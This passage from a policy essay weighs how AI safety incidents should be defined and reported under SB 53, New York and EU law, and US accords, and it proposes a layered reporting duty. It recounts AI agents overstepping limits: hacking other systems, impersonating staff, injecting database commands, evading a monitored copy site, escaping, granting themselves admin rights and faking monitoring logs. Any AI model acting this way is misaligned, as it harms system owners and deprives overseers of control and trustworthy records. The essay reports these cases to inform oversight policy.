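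Such figures would become outdated, though. If next year's agents work 20 times as fast, they could carry out the same attack in under five hours, and it would no longer meet the 24-hour test. Somebody would need the power to keep adjusting the numbers. Some failures also have no natural unit of measurement. An agent that fakes one entry in its developer's logs may be more worrying than one that sends 10,000 unwanted emails.

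The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations combine a rule for known dangers with something closer to a standard for unknown ones. Under the rule, countries must always report certain listed diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new kinds of influenza that infect people, without first judging how serious the outbreak is. For other events, officials answer four questions, such as whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread across borders, and must report it if the answer to any two is yes.

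Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify reporting an AI event before it does any harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm that follows. The theft of a frontier model's weights by a hostile group probably meets all three. The forty messages to the freight company do not meet the second. The conditions are useful for deciding what belongs on a list, though people will disagree about what is "likely".

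| | US securities rule | DORA | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Would a reasonable investor think it important? | Figures for clients, hours, losses and countries | Is the disease on the list? If not, four questions |
| Cost of applying it | High, since lawyers must judge each case | Low, if the firm has the data | Very low for listed diseases |
| Main weakness | Firms disclose minor incidents to be safe | Figures go out of date | The list includes only known dangers |
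| Closest AI equivalent | "Significant" in the federal guidance | California's casualty and damage figures | A duty to report any theft of weights |

### Who should choose

A legislature is the right body to make the value judgements, such as whether to require a report after one casualty or only after more than 50, because voters can remove its members. An agency usually knows more about the technology and can act without a new vote, but agencies vary a lot in speed. NHTSA amended its order on car crashes three times in four years, while CISA has not finished its first rule. A code that companies help to draft can draw on people who know what the logs contain, but a company can decline to sign it, as Meta did with the EU's code.

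The quickest method is a voluntary accord. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives the results. The companies should also ensure that their models don't hack other systems. But as Mascellino reports them, none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government or the victim if a model hacks another system.

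Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House moved beyond self-policing, at least in its language. The leaders of the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that notification was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the full statement, which requires companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" but doesn't define an incident or specify how soon "immediately" is. Read literally, it covers a teenager who tricks a chatbot into swearing, so a developer that wants to obey it still has to set its own threshold.

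The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, so Michael's system may collect reports without a binding definition of which incidents companies must report.

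Voluntary reporting has had one notable success. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, where they probed for hidden pages, tried to inject commands into a database and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they detected that it was a copy and twice returned to the real one. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, recounts that both organisations published reports though no law required them to. Trajectory admitted that its oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before testing, monitor tests as they run and report fully afterwards.

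Neely thinks good practice should come before law. He points to Lloyd's Register, which inspected vessels for insurers decades before governments regulated ships, and to Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers funded from 1894 to test electrical devices. Regulators later adopted much of what these private bodies had worked out.

The history is a good argument for basing the law on real incident reports, but a weaker one for waiting. Insurers lost money when a ship sank, so they had a strong reason to inspect it properly. Nobody had a comparable stake in Trajectory's test. Neely himself says that each of the two organisations was disciplined by the certainty that the other would publish. If an agent never leaves its developer's servers, there is no second party to do so. Even when there is a victim, it may not know about the incident until the developer tells it, as with Australia's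 Medicare portal.

### Who can change the definitions in force

California's law gives officials little power to revise what counts as an incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, records that an earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The legislature removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to make them. The department has no duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the part of the law that the events of 2026 called most into question.

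The Office of Emergency Services can change the duty indirectly, by accepting an equivalent or stricter federal rule. Under the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, that rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require any reports to go to California, so the state could accept a stricter definition and stop receiving reports. If the federal rule later becomes too weak, the Office must withdraw its acceptance. The task force's October statement is unlikely to qualify, because an undefined duty can't be shown to be as strict as a defined one.

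New York's office may have more power. KPMG says the office's tasks include updating definitions in line with developments in technology and standards. But KPMG describes the job of California's Department of Technology in nearly the same words, and that department can only make recommendations. New York's office may also be limited to recommendations, or its role may not cover the incident definition at all.

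The California Legislature is most likely to act soon. In December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk to one death or serious injury. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost, reports that the bill would also require companies to disclose incidents like that year's losses of control. The bill would let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports amending it.

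The lower figure would have side effects, because SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" in several places. At present, the faked logs in the Hugging Face case count as an incident only if they indicate a risk of a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under Bauer-Kahan's figure, they would only have to indicate a risk of one serious injury, which is far easier to argue. The change would also affect the risk assessments that developers must publish or send to the state. A legislature that wanted only more incident reports could lower the reporting threshold and leave the other duties unchanged.

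If the bill passes in 2027, it will ordinarily take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. That is quick for a legislature, but developers may release and replace several generations of models in that time.

In Europe, the Commission can publish guidance within months, but the Parliament and the Council must amend the AI Act to add a fifth kind of harm to its list. In the United States, a federal law could override the states' laws. KPMG notes that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 aimed to limit differences between state AI laws, and that the White House sent Congress recommendations in March 2026. It is still unclear whether the administration will challenge the three states' safety laws.

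| Definition | Who can change it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| California, critical safety incident | Legislature; Office of Emergency Services indirectly | Amend the law; accept an equivalent or stricter federal rule |
| California, which developers the law covers | Legislature, with annual advice from the Department of Technology | Amend the law |
| New York, critical safety incident | Legislature; perhaps the office in the Department of Financial Services | Amend the law; the office's power is unclear |
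| EU, serious incident | Parliament and Council; Commission by guidance | Amend the Act; interpret it without binding force |
| US federal control incident | NIST, NSA and CISA | Rewrite the voluntary guidance |

A federal law that set only a minimum would let states keep requiring more. A federal law that overrode state laws would give developers a single definition, but only Congress could widen it if it proved too narrow. It would also stop states from experimenting with their own definitions just as the first annual reports began to show what those definitions had missed.

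### The case against a binding definition

Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which responding early can entrench ineffective policies and responding late can leave the public exposed. The spread of California's definition supports the first concern. New York and Illinois adopted it, including its gaps, before California had published any annual report on how it worked. The CSB's thresholds for chemical accidents also appear not to have changed since 2020.

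But waiting entrenches mistakes too, because each developer builds its logs, training and software around the definition it has chosen and will later resist changing them. Waiting also produces little evidence, because companies choose which events to disclose. The objection is strongest against a complicated rule with no review date, and much weaker against a short rule that the legislature must review in two years.

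Companies may also capture the process. The committee's analysis of SB 53 lists more than a dozen ways amendments narrowed the bill, including its incident definition, "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups still opposed the bill, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, wanted further amendments.

Voluntary accords don't avoid this problem. The companies that signed the White House accord had to agree to every word, and it contains no reporting duty. Nobody outside those talks knows what the companies refused to sign, whereas California's process at least left a public list of changes, which critics could use when they asked for broader incident provisions.

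Officials may not know enough to set the definition. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the administration's new project, although it has more experience than any other agency with cyber incident reports. CISA did help write the federal guidance on control incidents, which appeared eleven days later. California sends its AI incident reports to an office that mostly prepares for earthquakes and fires.

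Limited expertise in government is a better argument against vague standards than against binding rules. An office that has to decide whether an agent's behaviour was "significant" needs expert staff every time a report arrives. An office with a list of reportable incidents needs most of its expertise only while writing the list, and can borrow experts for that. The people who can help are few and often change employers, and both the state and the companies it oversees hire them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

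### A layered design

These arguments point to a precise rule for the few events that officials need to hear about at once and a looser standard for the rest. One version would give a frontier developer 72 hours to report once it had facts that supported a reasonable belief that any of the following had happened:

- Somebody copied or altered a frontier model's weights without permission.
- An agent, without instructions to do so, logged in to or ran code on somebody else's system without the owner's permission.
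- An agent gave itself administrator rights or falsified the records its developer uses to monitor it, except in an evaluation whose written purpose was to elicit this.
- A model gave a real user expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A model's action helped to cause a death or a hospital admission.

The duty would apply whether or not the developer had released the model, and only the last item requires anyone to be hurt. The developer could submit an incomplete first report. It would also have to tell any outside organisation affected, so that victims would not have to wait for officials to tell them.

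A second tier would cover other events that fit the federal definitions of a control incident or a near miss, with the word "significant" removed from those definitions. Every quarter, each developer would send a signed, confidential list with one line for each kind of event and the number of times it occurred. An agent that made the same mistake 400 times would take up one line, which deals with most of the problem of small repeated harms. Developers could volunteer fuller accounts under a limited safe harbour. A vague standard does less damage in this tier, because a developer that misclassifies an event would leave a line off a list rather than fail to report an emergency.

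Suppose developers record 1,000 events in a year, and 30 are on the mandatory list. An official who spends a day reading each of those 30 reports needs 30 days. If each of the other 970 events had a one-line entry that took five minutes to read, those would take about ten more days. Checking the logs behind 50 of them, at half a day each, would take 25. The total is about 65 days, less than a third of one person's working year, compared with 1,000 days to read a full report on every event.

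The events of 2026 are a rough test of the design. The mandatory list would have covered both the attack on Hugging Face and the breach of the Medicare portal. OpenAI would have had to tell the Australian government within three days, when in fact it took a month. The visa applications, the false police tip and the forty messages would have gone in the quarterly lists, but the developer would still have had to tell the State Department, the Philadelphia police and the freight company.

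The escapes that OpenAI's staff saw in late May would have appeared in the list for the quarter ending 30 June. An official might have read it at about the time the agents reached Hugging Face, too late to help much. The design would also have missed the Epoch AI incident, because Trajectory Labs tests frontier models but does not train them. The legislature could extend the duty to evaluators, whose work is to provoke such behaviour, though small firms would need a simpler form.

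Any list written today will leave out something important, so the law needs a way to add to it. Between reviews, the agency could add by regulation any event that meets the three conditions Gomez and colleagues propose. The addition would lapse after two years unless the legislature confirmed it. For example, if three developers reported 30 cases of AI agents filing documents on live government websites, and one filing had nearly sent armed police to a stranger's home, the agency would have good grounds to add such filings to the list. The original list should stay in force if the legislature misses its review date. Otherwise, a company that disliked the list could get rid of it just by delaying the vote.

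The agency should publish the evidence before each review, including how many past events every proposed change would have added or removed. After a change, it should also keep counting events under the old wording for at least a year, as the FAA did.

This arrangement would settle several disputes between developers and officials. Theft of model weights would count even if it had not yet hurt anybody, behaviour during a test would count unless the test's written purpose was to provoke it, and a company could not postpone the deadline by ordering another review. Whether the casualty threshold is 50 or one would matter much less, because no item on the list depends on it.

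Other disputes would continue. People who think the public is entitled to hear about every escape will object to confidential lists, and publishing the totals would only partly satisfy them. The list does not cover hacking that a person told an agent to do, and some officials will want that reported too. It also would not help with agents built on smaller models, or with harms such as chatbot users' delusions, which have no date from which to count the 72 hours. A developer that doesn't monitor its agents properly would still sign an empty list, and only an auditor with access to its logs could show that incidents were missing.
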